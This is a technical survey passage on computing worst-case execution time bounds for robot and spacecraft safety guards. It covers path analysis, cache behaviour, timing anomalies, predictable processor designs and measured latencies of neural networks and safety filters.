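Once the graph is complete, the analyser gives each block a maximum execution time. Bound-T adds up the times of the block's instructions, assuming that each instruction's time is constant. Holsti and colleagues could assume this because DSPs and embedded processors, especially those for space, tend to have simple instruction timing. Holsti wrote in *Stack analysis tool that really work?*, a forum thread started by pozz (2021), that Bound-T still supported only processors with no caches that needed modelling.

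The 21020 normally completes one instruction per cycle, and its manual lists the exceptions. A jump leaves two idle cycles unless the programmer uses the delayed form and fills them with useful instructions. A one-instruction loop that runs only once or twice also takes two extra cycles, and slow external memory adds waiting time. An analyser can account for all of these delays given the program and the memory layout.

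The processor has a small instruction cache, which saves a cycle when an instruction reads data from program memory, but not on the first pass through a loop. Counting the extra cycle on every pass gives a safe bound. If all eight coefficient reads in each of the guard's tests were affected, the bound would rise from 818 to 1,330 cycles. The guard would actually take only 826 cycles if the cache held the whole loop.

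Some delays depend on the route between blocks. Zhao, Kreahling and colleagues, in *Improving WCET by Applying Worst-Case Path Optimizations*, adapted a timing analyser to the StarCore SC100, a DSP with no caches. A conditional branch on this chip takes three cycles longer if the processor follows it. The processor fetches instructions in groups of four words, and it loses one more cycle if the instruction it jumps to is split between two groups. An analyser can account for these delays by assigning times to the edges of the graph as well as to the blocks. However, adding one instruction elsewhere in the program can shift the code and change the delays, so a bound applies to only one build.

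The instruction times can come from a manual or from measurements. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, present a free analyser for two inexpensive microcontrollers. One is Texas Instruments' MSP430FR5994, which executes instructions strictly one after another. They checked many of the manual's times on the chip itself, and all were exact. Sequences of instructions took exactly the sum of the individual times. For the other chip, the ESP32-C6, they measured each type of instruction themselves. An addition or an ordinary multiplication takes one cycle, a read from the main working memory takes three, and a division takes ten. Hölscher and colleagues warn that the analyser can't detect errors in the instruction times, and that such an error would affect every bound it computes.

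### Finding the longest path

The last step is to find the slowest route through the graph. Listing every route quickly becomes impractical. Wilhelm and colleagues give an example with a loop that contains two choices:

```
start --> A --> exit
          |
          B
         / \
        C   D
         \ /
          E
         / \
        F   G
         \ /
          H --> back to A
```

Block A takes 3 cycles, B takes 5, C 7, D 4, E 6, F 8, G 5 and H 2. Block A tests whether to continue the loop and runs at most 100 times, so the rest of the loop runs at most 99 times. Each pass can follow four routes, so 99 passes can follow 4⁹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹.

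Li and Malik, in *Performance Analysis of Embedded Software Using Implicit Path Enumeration*, avoid the list by counting how often each block runs, without recording the order. This turns the search into an integer linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of whole numbers under linear constraints. If each letter now stands for the number of times its block runs, the program for this graph is:

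```
maximise    3A + 5B + 7C + 4D + 6E + 8F + 5G + 2H

subject to  A = 1 + H        (enter A from the start or from H)
            A = 1 + B        (leave A for the exit or for B)
            B = C + D
            C + D = E
            E = F + G
            F + G = H
            A <= 100         (the loop bound)
            all counts are whole numbers, zero or more
```

Under the equations, the processor leaves each block as often as it enters it. The cycle count is largest when the processor takes the slower block at each choice, which gives A = 100, B = C = E = F = H = 99 and D = G = 0. The bound is 300 + 99 × 28 = 3,072 cycles.

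The solver has to find the true maximum. A nearly optimal answer is good enough in many uses of integer programming, but Wilhelm and colleagues point out that it would be unsafe here, because the program might have a slower path than the one the solver found. Finding the true maximum can take a long time for a large program but is rarely a problem for a small guard.

The maximum may belong to a route that the real program can never take. Suppose C prepares a backup command after a rejection and F processes an accepted command. The two can't run in the same pass, but the equations allow it. In the forum thread, Holsti gave a similar example and wrote that Bound-T usually doesn't detect such conflicts. An engineer who knows about this one can add the constraint C + F ≤ B, which lowers the bound to 2,775 cycles. Putting the two tasks in the two branches of a single if-else statement would let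 the analyser rule out the route without the added constraint.

Zhao and colleagues' analyser lists routes, but only those for a single pass through a loop. It works from the innermost loops outwards and treats each analysed loop as a single block. Twenty if-statements in one loop can still produce more than a million routes, so the analyser splits complicated loops into sections. Either method works well for a guard with few branches.

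### Stopping at the first violation

For the 64-inequality guard, the analyser maximises 12*T* + 50*S*, where *T* is the number of tests and *S* the number of selections, subject to *T* ≤ 64 and *S* = 1. This integer program gives a bound of 818 cycles.

A programmer might try to speed up the guard by stopping at the first inequality that fails, since the guard will reject the command anyway. This allows smaller values of *T*, but the largest is still 64. If each test still takes 12 cycles, the bound does not change.

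| Result of the tests | Tests all 64 | Stops at the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| First inequality fails | 818 cycles | 62 cycles |
| First failure is the 32nd | 818 cycles | 434 cycles |
| Only the last one fails | 818 cycles | 818 cycles |
| None fails | 818 cycles | 818 cycles |

The guard must test all 64 inequalities before accepting a command, so the second version saves time only on rejected commands. At best it sends the backup command 7.56 microseconds sooner, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels about a hundredth of a millimetre. It also makes latency vary from 62 to 818 cycles. Holding each result until the bound has passed would remove both this variation and the time saved.

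Early stopping can also make test results misleading. If an engineer tests only unsafe commands that each violate one of the first ten inequalities, the maximum observed execution time will be at most 170 cycles, about a fifth of the WCET.

On the 21020, leaving the loop early could even raise the bound slightly, because it requires a special jump that adds two idle cycles unless the programmer fills them. If only the last inequality fails, the guard could then take 820 cycles. The version that tests every inequality needs no jump, because the processor has an instruction that returns the smaller of two numbers. The guard can use it to keep the smallest margin by which any inequality holds and accept the command if that margin is not negative. The selection must also take the same 50 cycles for both outcomes, or the total will vary. If one outcome takes longer, the bound has to use the longer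 time.

### Coding rules

A few restrictions on the guard's code make the bound possible to compute and keep it valid when someone changes the program.

Recursion, in which a function calls itself, is best avoided. Bound-T doesn't accept it. Dall'Olio's tool does if it can limit the number of calls, but the resulting time bound can be very loose. For a recursive merge sort of 256 items, it found a limit of 511 calls and assumed that each one took as long as merging the full list, although most calls merge only a few items.

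A guard should also not request memory while running, because the time needed to find a free block can depend on what the program has requested and released before. It can instead reserve all the memory it needs at start-up. AbsInt does not allow the standard memory-allocation functions in code analysed by its commercial tool, aiT. Dall'Olio's tool will not compile a real-time function that allocates memory, even if the allocation happens inside a library. It also rejects calls through pointers, where the function being called may not be known until the program runs.

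Every loop needs a constant limit. On the 21020, a loop whose counter is set to zero runs 2³² (about 4.3 billion) times instead of being skipped. If the guard read its number of inequalities from a settings file and the entry was missing, it might spend more than eight minutes on a single command. Loops that wait for a device, such as a neural accelerator, also need a maximum number of passes.

Division, square roots and library functions need particular care because one line of source code can call a long routine. The SC100 has no division instruction for whole numbers and no floating-point hardware, so it does this work in software. A guard can often avoid it. The two-brake filter divided by |*a*|², which was always 5, so the guard can multiply by 0.2 instead. For a robot moving forward, the guard can test whether the speed *v* is at most √(6*d*) by comparing *v*² with 6*d*. If the guard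 needs the root's value, it can run a fixed number of approximation steps, provided someone has shown that the remaining error is small enough for every possible input.

Hölscher and colleagues' tests show how much library routines can affect the accuracy of a bound. On the MSP430, their analyser marked its bounds for eight test programs as unreliable because it couldn't fully analyse the library routines they used. Five of these bounds were too low. For one program, which solves quadratic equations, the analyser computed a bound of 14,961 cycles, but the program took 807,038, about 54 times as long. On the ESP32-C6, the analyser could include the library code, and its bound for the same program was 132,068 cycles, well above the measured 19,857.

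On both chips, every bound without a warning was at least as high as the longest measured time, though each program ran only five times, always with the same input. Some bounds were much closer to the measured times than others. On the MSP430, the bound for a binary search was 186 cycles and the longest run took 134. For a matrix multiplication, the bound was seven times the longest run.

Nearly all the analysers that Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed compute the time for a program that runs without interruption. The programmer therefore has to either block interrupts while the guard runs or add the time spent handling them to the 818 cycles.

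## What caches, pipelines and speculation do to the bound

The bound of 818 cycles for the 64-inequality guard assumes that the processor never waits for data. On a processor with a cache, some of the data may still be in main memory. The guard reads 512 coefficients of four bytes each. A cache loads memory in blocks called lines, and the coefficients fill 64 lines of 32 bytes. Suppose that a read takes no extra time if its line is already in the cache (a hit) and 60 extra cycles if it is not (a miss).

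Without a model of the cache, an analyser must count all 512 reads as misses, which gives a bound of 818 + 512 × 60 = 31,538 cycles, or 315 microseconds at 100 MHz. The eight coefficients of one inequality fill exactly one cache line, so the first read should load the line and the other seven should hit. If the analyser can prove that each line misses only once, the bound falls to 818 + 64 × 60 = 4,658 cycles, or 47 microseconds.

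Both figures leave out instruction fetches, which usually go through a cache too. They are also based on the assumptions that the limits and the eight inputs are already available and that no other core or device is using the memory.

### Proving that a read will hit

The analyser can't just simulate the cache, because the initial contents are unknown and later contents depend on the path through the program. Tracking every possible cache state separately soon takes too long. *A Survey on Static Cache Analysis for Real-Time Systems* (Lv, Guan and colleagues, 2016) describes a method from the 1990s, now part of AbsInt's aiT, that keeps two summaries for each point in the program. The "must" summary lists the lines that are in the cache whichever path the program took, and the "may" summary lists those that could be. A read is a certain hit if its line is in the must summary, a certain miss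 if its line is not in the may summary, and unclassified otherwise.

Each memory line can go into only one small group of places in the cache, called a set. When a set is full, a cache with the least-recently-used (LRU) policy makes room for a new line by discarding the one that has gone unused longest. The analyser therefore records an age for each line. In a set with four places, the ages run from 1 for the most recently used line to 4 for the line that will be discarded next.

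Suppose one branch of an if-statement leaves a line at age 1 and the other leaves it at age 3. Where the branches meet, the analyser keeps the higher age, 3, in the must summary and the lower age, 1, in the may summary. If the program then reads two new lines from the same set, the ages become 5 and 3. An age of 5 means the line may be gone, so the analyser removes it from the must summary. The line stays in the may summary, and the next read of it is unclassified.

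In the guard, a single instruction in the inner loop reads all 512 coefficients, sometimes hitting the cache and sometimes missing. The analyser can handle this by treating the first pass through the inner loop separately from the other seven. It leaves the first read unclassified, then adds the line to the must summary, so the next seven reads are certain hits.

This works because the addresses follow a simple pattern. The binary search in the guard's speed table is harder to analyse because the addresses it reads depend on the measured distance. The table's 100 entries fill 13 cache lines, and the analyser may have to treat each read as one that could touch any of them. Each such read also makes the analysis less precise for other lines, since it may have pushed any of them closer to eviction.

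Persistence analysis instead proves that a line misses at most once, without determining when. This helps if the guard uses its coefficients more than once, for example to check both the learned controller's command and a modified version of it. With no data misses, the two passes and the final selection take 1,586 cycles. The bound is 5,426 cycles if the analysis proves that the 64 coefficient lines stay in the cache between passes, and 9,266 if it cannot. A 4-kilobyte LRU cache with four places per set has 32 sets, each of which receives two of the coefficient lines. They all stay in the cache as long as the guard uses no more than two other lines from any set.

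Even specialists have made mistakes in these proofs. Lv and colleagues report that the original persistence analysis was unsafe because it could underestimate a line's age, and that later researchers corrected it. An early method for processors with two levels of cache had a similar error. When it could not determine whether a read would reach the second cache, it assumed the read would. This seemingly cautious assumption could make lines in the second cache appear more recently used than they were, so the method could predict hits that were really misses.

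### Why the replacement policy matters

LRU is the easiest policy to analyse because the program's recent reads determine exactly what is in the cache. Once the program has read *k* different lines from a set with *k* places, the set holds those lines in a known order, whatever it held before. Under other policies, the unknown starting state affects the contents for longer. *Timing predictability of cache replacement policies* (Reineke, Grund and colleagues, 2007) proposes measuring this delay by the number of different lines a program must read. *Caches in WCET Analysis* (Reineke, 2008) gives the results for sets with eight places.

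| Policy | Reads until no old line can remain | Reads until the exact state is known |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | 8 | 8 |
| Pseudo-LRU, a cheaper approximation | 13 | 19 |
| First-in, first-out (FIFO) | 15 | 23 |

FIFO discards the line that entered the set first, even if the program has just used it. Suppose the guard's eight inputs also go through the cache and fill one of its only two lines. The guard reads the input line in every test, so under LRU that line misses only once. FIFO evicts it in about every second test, which causes about 31 more misses per run and adds roughly 1,900 cycles.

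Kahlen and Reineke (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Quantitative Cache Analysis*, proved that a single line that misses once under LRU can miss any number of times under FIFO. However, the total number of misses over all lines is limited. For example, a FIFO set with four places never has more than 4/3 as many misses as an LRU set with two places that starts empty. They added such limits to the integer program that finds the longest path. In their tests on 41 programs with a model of a simple Arm processor, the bounds for FIFO came close to those for LRU.

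Such results matter because few commercial processors use LRU, which needs more complex hardware and more power. Kahlen and Reineke list Intel's XScale and some ARM9 and ARM11 processors as using FIFO. Motorola's ColdFire 5307 was harder to analyse because a single counter, shared by the whole cache, chose which entry to replace. According to *Time-Predictable Computer Architecture* (2009), an analyser could in effect rely on only a quarter of that cache.

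The replacement policy also affects testing. Lv and colleagues point out that under policies other than LRU, an empty cache is not necessarily the worst starting state. Emptying the cache before each test run could therefore miss the guard's slowest case, which might occur with some leftover contents.

### Interruptions

All these proofs consider only the guard's own reads. If another task interrupts the guard, that task's reads can evict the guard's lines, and the analyser's summaries then no longer describe the cache. In the guard that makes two passes, an interruption between them can evict all 64 lines. The second pass then misses on every line again, which adds 3,840 cycles on top of the time the interrupting task takes.

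An interruption delays the one-pass guard much less, because the guard never returns to a cache line of coefficients after finishing with it. The interruption can cause one more miss on the line in use, plus misses on the guard's inputs and code. Unless the guard blocks interrupts, its bound must include the delay from these misses for every interruption that might occur.

Other tasks also run between control steps. The guard's next run takes 818 cycles if they leave the coefficients in the cache, but it can take 4,658 if the learned controller fills the cache with its own data. A benchmark that calls the guard a million times in a row would measure the fast case almost every time, so its maximum could be less than a fifth of what the guard needs on a working robot.

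### When a hit is slower than a miss

On some processors, it is unsafe to count every unclassified read as a miss, because a hit can make the whole program slower. This is called a timing anomaly. Reineke, Wachter and colleagues explain it in *A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies* with five tasks, which represent small steps inside a processor and share two execution units. The durations in the version below are made up for illustration.

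Task A reads memory and takes 2 cycles on a cache hit or 4 on a miss. B needs A's result and takes 5 cycles on unit 2. C becomes ready at cycle 3 and takes 3 cycles, also on unit 2. D takes 3 cycles and E takes 2, both on unit 1, and both wait for C. As soon as a unit is free, it starts whatever task is ready.

```
cycle          0    5    10   15
A hits
  unit 1       AA........DDDEE
  unit 2       ..BBBBBCCC.....

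A misses
  unit 1       AAAA..DDDEE
  unit 2       ...CCCBBBBB
```

If A hits, B is ready at cycle 2 and takes unit 2 just before C needs it. C then waits until cycle 7, which delays D and E, and the work takes 15 cycles. If A misses, C gets the unit first, B runs while D and E are running, and the work takes 11 cycles. The hit therefore makes the work 4 cycles longer, even though it saves 2 cycles at A. An analyser that assumed a miss would report a bound of 11 cycles for work that can take 15.

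Processors that execute instructions strictly in order can also have timing anomalies. Reineke and colleagues cite the ColdFire 5307, where a miss can leave the cache in a better state for later code than a hit does, because of the shared counter.

The guard's bound of 4,658 cycles could fail for a related reason. It adds 60 cycles per miss to the time with no misses, which is safe only if a miss never delays the program by more than 60 cycles. Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues (2025) call a larger delay an amplification anomaly and give the first formal definition of it in *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines*. They studied models of two small in-order cores, not commercial chips. One was an ordinary design, and the other was SIC, a variant that earlier researchers had developed for predictable timing.

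In the ordinary core, instruction fetches and data reads share one connection to memory, which serves whichever request arrives first. Rouizi and colleagues give a four-instruction example in which a hit takes 1 cycle and a miss takes 3. If the first instruction's read hits, the fourth instruction is fetched early and the program ends in cycle 14. If the read misses, that fetch waits for two other data reads and the program ends in cycle 19, so a miss that takes 2 cycles longer than a hit delays the end by 5.

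SIC makes all memory accesses in program order. The same program ends in cycle 17 after a hit and cycle 19 after a miss, so the delay is exactly the miss's 2 extra cycles. Enforcing this order makes the timing predictable but slows the best case, while the worst case is the same as on the ordinary core.

Rouizi and colleagues then compared every pair of runs of short programs, more than 450,000 pairs on the ordinary core and 21 million on SIC. They found no case on either core in which a hit was slower overall than a miss, and they proved that none exists in their model of SIC. The programs had at most four or five instructions and no branches, so the search is weak evidence about longer programs on the ordinary core.

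SIC still has amplification anomalies. An instruction fetch that misses may have to wait for an earlier data read to finish, while a fetch that hits doesn't. SIC's designers had proved a limit on such delays, but in one example the limit was 15 cycles, five times the memory latency, when the actual delay was 4. If each of the guard's 64 misses had to be allowed five times as long, 300 cycles instead of 60, the bound would rise from 4,658 to 20,018 cycles.

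Reineke and Sen, in *Sound and Efficient WCET Analysis in the Presence of Timing Anomalies*, assume that most if not all modern processors have timing anomalies. An analyser for such a processor has to follow both the hit and the miss for every unclassified read, and the guard's 64 unclassified reads could in principle produce 2⁶⁴ combinations. They reduce the work by precomputing how far any state of the processor can fall behind any other. In a small model with 555 states, this was never more than 7 cycles. If the hit path is 60 cycles ahead of the miss path and can lose at most 7 cycles of that lead, the analyser can safely drop the hit path.

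Sometimes a timing difference can grow without limit. Reineke and Sen describe a processor with two execution units, each fast at a different type of instruction. A loop takes either 3 or 4 cycles per pass, depending on which unit gets the first instruction, and the total difference grows by a cycle with every pass. No fixed allowance covers this, so the analyser has to multiply the remaining time by 4/3 instead.

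### Branch prediction, reordering and clock speed

Many processors predict which way a branch will go and start on the instructions that follow before the branch is resolved. A wrong prediction typically wastes almost as many cycles as the pipeline has stages. It can also fill the cache with instructions from the wrong path. This is another source of anomalies, because a cache miss on the wrong path can stall the processor until the branch is resolved, while a hit lets it continue down that path and evict useful lines.

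Branch predictions depend on the results of earlier branches, so the guard's execution time depends on what ran before it. *Time-Predictable Computer Architecture* reports that on the Pentium III, Pentium 4 and UltraSPARC III, a loop can take longer when it runs fewer iterations. On such a processor, a guard that stops at the first violated inequality might take longer to reject a command after 63 tests than to accept one after 64. If so, timing only the full-length run would miss the worst case.

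Out-of-order processors start each instruction as soon as its inputs and an execution unit are available. This causes the conflict between B and C. The Pentium 4 could have more than a hundred instructions in progress at once. Even for the PowerPC 755, a chip from 1998, analysers had to track up to 1,000 states per instruction, and *Time-Predictable Computer Architecture* judged the analysis of out-of-order processors practically infeasible.

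A processor may also change its clock speed to save power. Doubling the clock speed halves the time for the guard's 818 cycles of computing, but it doesn't make main memory any faster. A miss that takes 60 cycles at 100 MHz takes 600 nanoseconds, so 64 misses take 38.4 microseconds at any clock speed. Raising the clock speed from 100 MHz to 1 GHz therefore shortens the bound by only about a sixth, from 46.6 to 39.2 microseconds. At 50 MHz the bound is 54.8 microseconds. An engineer who converts a bound from cycles to microseconds has to use the lowest clock speed the processor may use while the guard runs, or fix the speed.

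### Keeping the guard's data out of the cache's control

The simplest fix is to stop relying on the cache. Jacob (1999), in *Cache Design for Embedded Real-Time Systems*, reported that many real-time systems switched caching off and planned for the slowest memory access every time. Alternatives include locking the guard's lines into the cache and copying its coefficients to scratchpad memory, as on a DSP. The table assumes that an uncached read takes as long as a miss.

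| Arrangement | Bound | At 100 MHz | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache switched off | 31,538 cycles | 315 µs | Every run is slow |
| Cache on, one miss per line proved | 4,658 cycles | 47 µs | The analysis, and a processor on which it is valid |
| Lines locked in the cache | 818 cycles | 8 µs | 2 kilobytes less cache for other programs |
| Coefficients in scratchpad | 818 cycles | 8 µs | 2 kilobytes of scratchpad, and code to fill it |

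The warehouse robot's guard has 5 milliseconds, and even the slowest option uses only about 6 per cent of that. Switching the cache off may then be the best choice, because it needs no cache analysis. It would not work for the motor controller of Wabersich and colleagues, which has to finish everything within 150 microseconds.

Switching the cache off for the whole processor would also slow down everything else on it, including the learned controller if it runs there. Locking affects other programs less, because locking two kilobytes takes up only a sixteenth of a 32-kilobyte data cache. Locked lines also stay in place when another task interrupts the guard. But not every processor can lock lines, and the guard's instructions must be locked as well as its data.

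These measures deal only with memory. Engineers may also have to switch off branch prediction or out-of-order execution, if the processor allows it, which will slow the guard. *Time-Predictable Computer Architecture* summarises advice from earlier researchers, who recommend a processor with separate caches for instructions and data, a replacement policy such as LRU, fixed rules for branch prediction, and little reordering.

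### Processors designed for predictable timing

Some researchers have instead designed processors for which a bound is easy to compute. PRET, proposed by Edwards and Lee, has scratchpads instead of caches. Its six-stage pipeline takes instructions from six programs in turn. An instruction therefore never has to wait for the previous one from the same program, and the processor doesn't need to predict branches. The programs also access main memory in fixed turns. A special instruction makes a program wait until a set time, so a guard could use it to release each command at a fixed moment.

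However, each program gets only one cycle in six, so the guard's 818 cycles of work would take about 4,900 cycles, slightly more than on the processor with a cache. The other five programs could use the remaining cycles without slowing the guard down.

Other designs keep more of the usual hardware. Patmos is a VLIW processor that can start two instructions at once, and its instruction cache loads whole functions, so the guard's instructions could miss the cache only when the program calls a function or returns from one. MINOTAuR brings back branch prediction and some parallel execution, and its designers used a computer proof system to show that a pipeline that is further ahead in one cycle is never behind in the next. The designers of these processors had proved or argued for conditions they considered sufficient to rule out timing anomalies but, as Rouizi and colleagues point out, had not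 checked the processors against a formal definition of these anomalies. Rouizi and colleagues did this check for SIC and found the remaining amplification there.

### Falling back to a simple mode

In *Virtual Simple Architecture (VISA)*, Anantaraman, Seth and colleagues proposed giving a fast, unpredictable processor a second, simple mode, so that engineers need to compute bounds only for that mode. In the simple mode, the processor executes instructions in order, at most one per cycle, and predicts branches by a fixed rule. The program starts in the fast mode, and a timer checks that it is making enough progress. If the program falls behind, the processor switches to the simple mode for the rest of the run. Sha's sorting program used a timer in the same way.

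The program consists of several parts, and each has a checkpoint, the latest time by which it must finish in the fast mode:

checkpoint = deadline − switching time − simple-mode bounds of this part and all later parts

The formula includes all of the current part because nobody knows how much of it the fast mode had completed. Suppose the guard has a deadline of 6,000 cycles, switching takes 200 cycles, the programmer divides the 64 tests into four blocks of 16, and the simple mode's bound is still 4,658 cycles. The checkpoints are then as follows.

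| Part | Bound in simple mode | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests 1–16 | 1,152 cycles | cycle 1,142 |
| Tests 17–32 | 1,152 cycles | cycle 2,294 |
| Tests 33–48 | 1,152 cycles | cycle 3,446 |
| Tests 49–64 and the selection | 1,202 cycles | cycle 4,598 |

If the second block is unfinished at cycle 2,294, the processor switches modes and is ready at cycle 2,494. The last three blocks take at most 3,506 cycles in the simple mode, so the guard finishes by cycle 6,000. The simple-mode bounds must hold for any cache contents the fast mode leaves behind.

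Anantaraman and colleagues simulated six test programs, which ran about three to six times as fast on the complex processor as on a separate simple processor. They used the time saved to lower the clock speed and voltage, which cut power use by 43 to 61 per cent when deadlines were tight. No program missed a checkpoint in normal operation. When they emptied the caches and the branch predictor before up to 30 per cent of the runs, three programs missed checkpoints, but all six still met their deadlines.

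However, their bounds were not fully proved, because the part of their analyser that handled data caches was out of date and they instead added an allowance for data misses based on a recorded run. The method also needs a processor whose simple mode has the timing that the analyser assumes.

The fast mode doesn't shorten a guard's guaranteed response time. The deadline must still cover the simple mode's full bound plus the switching time, so the 4,658-cycle guard needs at least 4,858 cycles, and somewhat more to give the fast mode a chance to finish its first block. Other programs on the processor, such as the learned controller, can use the time the guard usually leaves over.

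## Measured latencies of guards and neural networks on general-purpose processors

Most neural networks do the same arithmetic on every run, while some guards search for a safe command and take longer when one is hard to find. Measurements only partly support engineers' frequent assumption that a hand-written guard runs in a predictable time and the network it checks does not.

### Three filters on spacecraft computers

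Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues timed a network and its guard for a small spacecraft that inspects another from nearby (*Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, 2024). The network reads 11 numbers, including the spacecraft's position, its velocity and the angle of the Sun, and outputs a thrust along each of three axes. A smaller version reads only position and velocity. The guard is a safety filter with six conditions. The spacecraft must not hit its target or stray too far from it, must slow down as it gets closer, and must keep to a speed limit along each axis.

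The filter has three versions. The explicit filter uses barrier functions designed in advance, so it only has to solve a small quadratic program (QP). The implicit filter first simulates a backup controller over the next 20 seconds, in 2 or 20 steps, and derives the QP's constraints from the predicted states. The discrete filter applies its constraints to the state that the command would produce one or ten seconds later. These constraints are often nonlinear, so it needs a general nonlinear solver.

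Three of the four computers were Nvidia Jetson boards, commercial hardware without special radiation protection. The fourth, the Unibap iX10, tolerates some radiation and has four processor cores. Dunlap and colleagues used only the CPUs, not the GPUs. On the Jetsons, they ran Python programs that exchanged data through the robot framework ROS 2 and tested 1,000 states per configuration. On the Unibap, they used C++ and simple scripts and tested 10,000 states.

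The table gives times in milliseconds on the Unibap and the smallest Jetson, the Orin Nano. The network and the filters ran separately, and the filters received random commands. Where a program had several settings or groups of test states, the table shows the range of the medians and the longest run across all of them.

| Program | Unibap median | Unibap maximum | Orin Nano median | Orin Nano maximum |
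|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.024–0.025 | 0.16 | 0.82–0.83 | 5.3 |
| Explicit filter | 0.11–0.12 | 0.42 | 4.4 | 148 |
| Implicit filter, 2 steps | 0.49–0.51 | 0.81 | 5.6–5.7 | 7.0 |
| Implicit filter, 20 steps | 5.3–5.6 | 9.2 | 17.0–17.4 | 64 |
| Discrete filter | 3.7–14.0 | 60,000 (cut off) | 16–27 | 367 |

On the Unibap, the network was faster than every filter, but its latency varied more relative to its median than that of some of the hand-written filters. The network's longest run took about six times its median, compared with less than four times for the explicit filter and less than twice for the implicit one.

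In three of the discrete filter's eight configurations on the Unibap, however, at least one run reached the 60-second limit at which Dunlap and colleagues stopped the solver, so the filter's true maximum latency is unknown. Such runs were rare. In the slowest configuration, the median was 14 milliseconds and the mean was 448 milliseconds, so at most about 75 of the 10,000 runs can have lasted the full minute. But a spacecraft that makes ten decisions a second makes 10,000 in about 17 minutes.

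Dunlap and colleagues estimate that the inspection task needs no more than ten decisions a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each. They conclude from the observed maxima that everything except the discrete filter is fast enough, but two of those maxima exceed the limit. The explicit filter once took 148 milliseconds on the Jetson Orin Nano, and the implicit filter once took 543 milliseconds on the Jetson AGX Xavier. The 543 figure may come from a recording mistake, because the median for that group of runs was 38.8 milliseconds, almost the same as the discrete filter's 38.9 on that board, while the same implicit filter had a median of 8.2 milliseconds on the other group of states.

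A later summary of the research programme, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), reports that the maximum latencies of the networks and most filters were "well below 2 milliseconds" on both kinds of board. However, every filter had a median latency of at least 2 milliseconds on the Jetsons.

### Fixed arithmetic and open-ended searches

The network has 11 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and six outputs, of which the spacecraft uses three. Each run takes 11 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 6 = 69,888 multiply-accumulates, regardless of the spacecraft's state. A DSP that completes one multiply-accumulate per cycle at 100 MHz would need about 0.7 milliseconds per run.

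Some engineers now train networks to imitate slow optimising controllers. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) cites the fixed structure of the calculation as one advantage. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) controlled a swinging pendulum, replacing an optimiser limited to 1.4 updates a second with a network that ran at 1,000 updates a second. They still put a safety filter after the network, because imitation alone doesn't guarantee that the commands respect the limits.

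The network does the same arithmetic on every run, but its run time on the Unibap varied from 0.022 to 0.156 milliseconds. Its weights take up about 280 kilobytes at four bytes each, so a run takes longer if other programs have pushed some of them out of the caches. The first run took up to 0.79 milliseconds because ONNX Runtime, the software that runs the network, compiles it on first use. Dunlap and colleagues listed these first runs separately, so the 0.156 maximum excludes them. An engineer would need to run the network once before the spacecraft depends on it.

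A QP solver needs little computation when the proposed command already satisfies every condition. If the command violates several, an active-set solver, the type used here, may have to revise its estimate of which conditions are tight several times. The explicit filter chooses only three thrusts, so it is unlikely to need many revisions.

On the Unibap, making the nonlinear solver's tolerance ten times stricter raised the discrete filter's median run time by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. Slow states are hard to predict. With a one-second prediction and the looser tolerance, the longest run took 17 seconds when the spacecraft started from states that were certainly in the safe set, and 1.5 seconds from states that might not be.

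The discrete filter's time also depended on which network it was checking. With the same settings, it never took more than 12 milliseconds with the 11-input network, but it once took 35 seconds with the six-input network. Dunlap and colleagues present it as an advantage that the guard runs faster when a network proposes safe commands. This dependence is a serious weakness for a timing guarantee, because the guard must also handle the worst commands the network might propose, and those may take the longest to check.

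Making a solver faster on average can lengthen its slowest run. *Robust and Efficient Embedded Convex Optimization through First-Order Adaptive Caching* (2025) describes a solver that adjusts one of its settings as it runs, which reduces the number of iterations it needs on most problems. On random problems the same size as a small drone's control problem, this cut the mean time from 23.5 to 12.5 milliseconds but made the slowest run 12.5 per cent longer.

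Limiting the number of iterations keeps the variation in execution time small. In *CA-AC-MPC* (2026), a plain network took 0.245 milliseconds. A policy that also ran an optimiser, planning ten steps ahead, took 1.6 milliseconds with a limit of one iteration and 3.0 milliseconds with a limit of ten. Even with the higher limit, the times varied by only about 0.3 milliseconds. Such a limit is enough for a controller that can tolerate a rough answer, but in a guard, stopping early may produce an unsafe command, as Wu and colleagues warned.

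### Delays from the surrounding software

The explicit filter's run of 148 milliseconds on the Orin Nano probably had little to do with its solver. That one run accounts for 89 per cent of the variance among the 1,000 times in its group. The implicit filter has more to compute, yet with two steps it never took longer than 7 milliseconds on the same board. The study did not record the cause of the delay, which may have been Python pausing to free memory, ROS 2 delaying a message, or the operating system giving the processor to another program.

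The software seems to have slowed the ordinary runs too. The network took about 33 times as long on the Orin Nano as on the Unibap, although the Unibap's maximum clock speed is only 2.4 times higher. The AGX Orin, a larger Jetson with twice as many cores and a faster clock, ran the network more slowly than the Orin Nano, which arithmetic speed can't explain. But Dunlap and colleagues changed the processor, the programming language and the way of passing data at once, so their results can't show how much each contributed. The C++ version also still ran on an operating system. The Unibap uses one based on Linux, according to *Time-Constrained Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (2025), whose tests used the same model of board.

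Kamaldar separated some of these effects on the ESP32-S3 microcontroller by timing the same filter code with interrupts on and off. The barrier function was a small neural network. For a simulated car that had to stay in its lane, computing the barrier function and its rates of change with interrupts on took a median of 97.0 microseconds and at most 103.2 over 1,000 states. With interrupts off, the maximum was 97.3, so interrupts had caused nearly all the variation. In a pendulum example, turning interrupts off removed only about half of the variation. The pendulum's network uses exponentials and logarithms, which can take the library different amounts of time to compute depending on their inputs.

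The complete filter for the car, including the QP, took a median of 98.2 microseconds and at most 105.5 with interrupts on. It solves the QP with a search that has at most two breakpoints per actuator, much like the finite-step method of Autenrieb and colleagues. Memory requests affected the latency more than interrupts did. With another standard way of computing the rates of change, the median was 48 microseconds when the program reserved its memory in advance and 144 when it requested memory on every call.

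Kamaldar took these measurements under favourable conditions, with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth switched off and the clock speed fixed. Kamaldar also made 16 untimed calls first, so the weights may already have been in the cache. Kamaldar states that the maxima are not bounds on the worst-case execution time (WCET).

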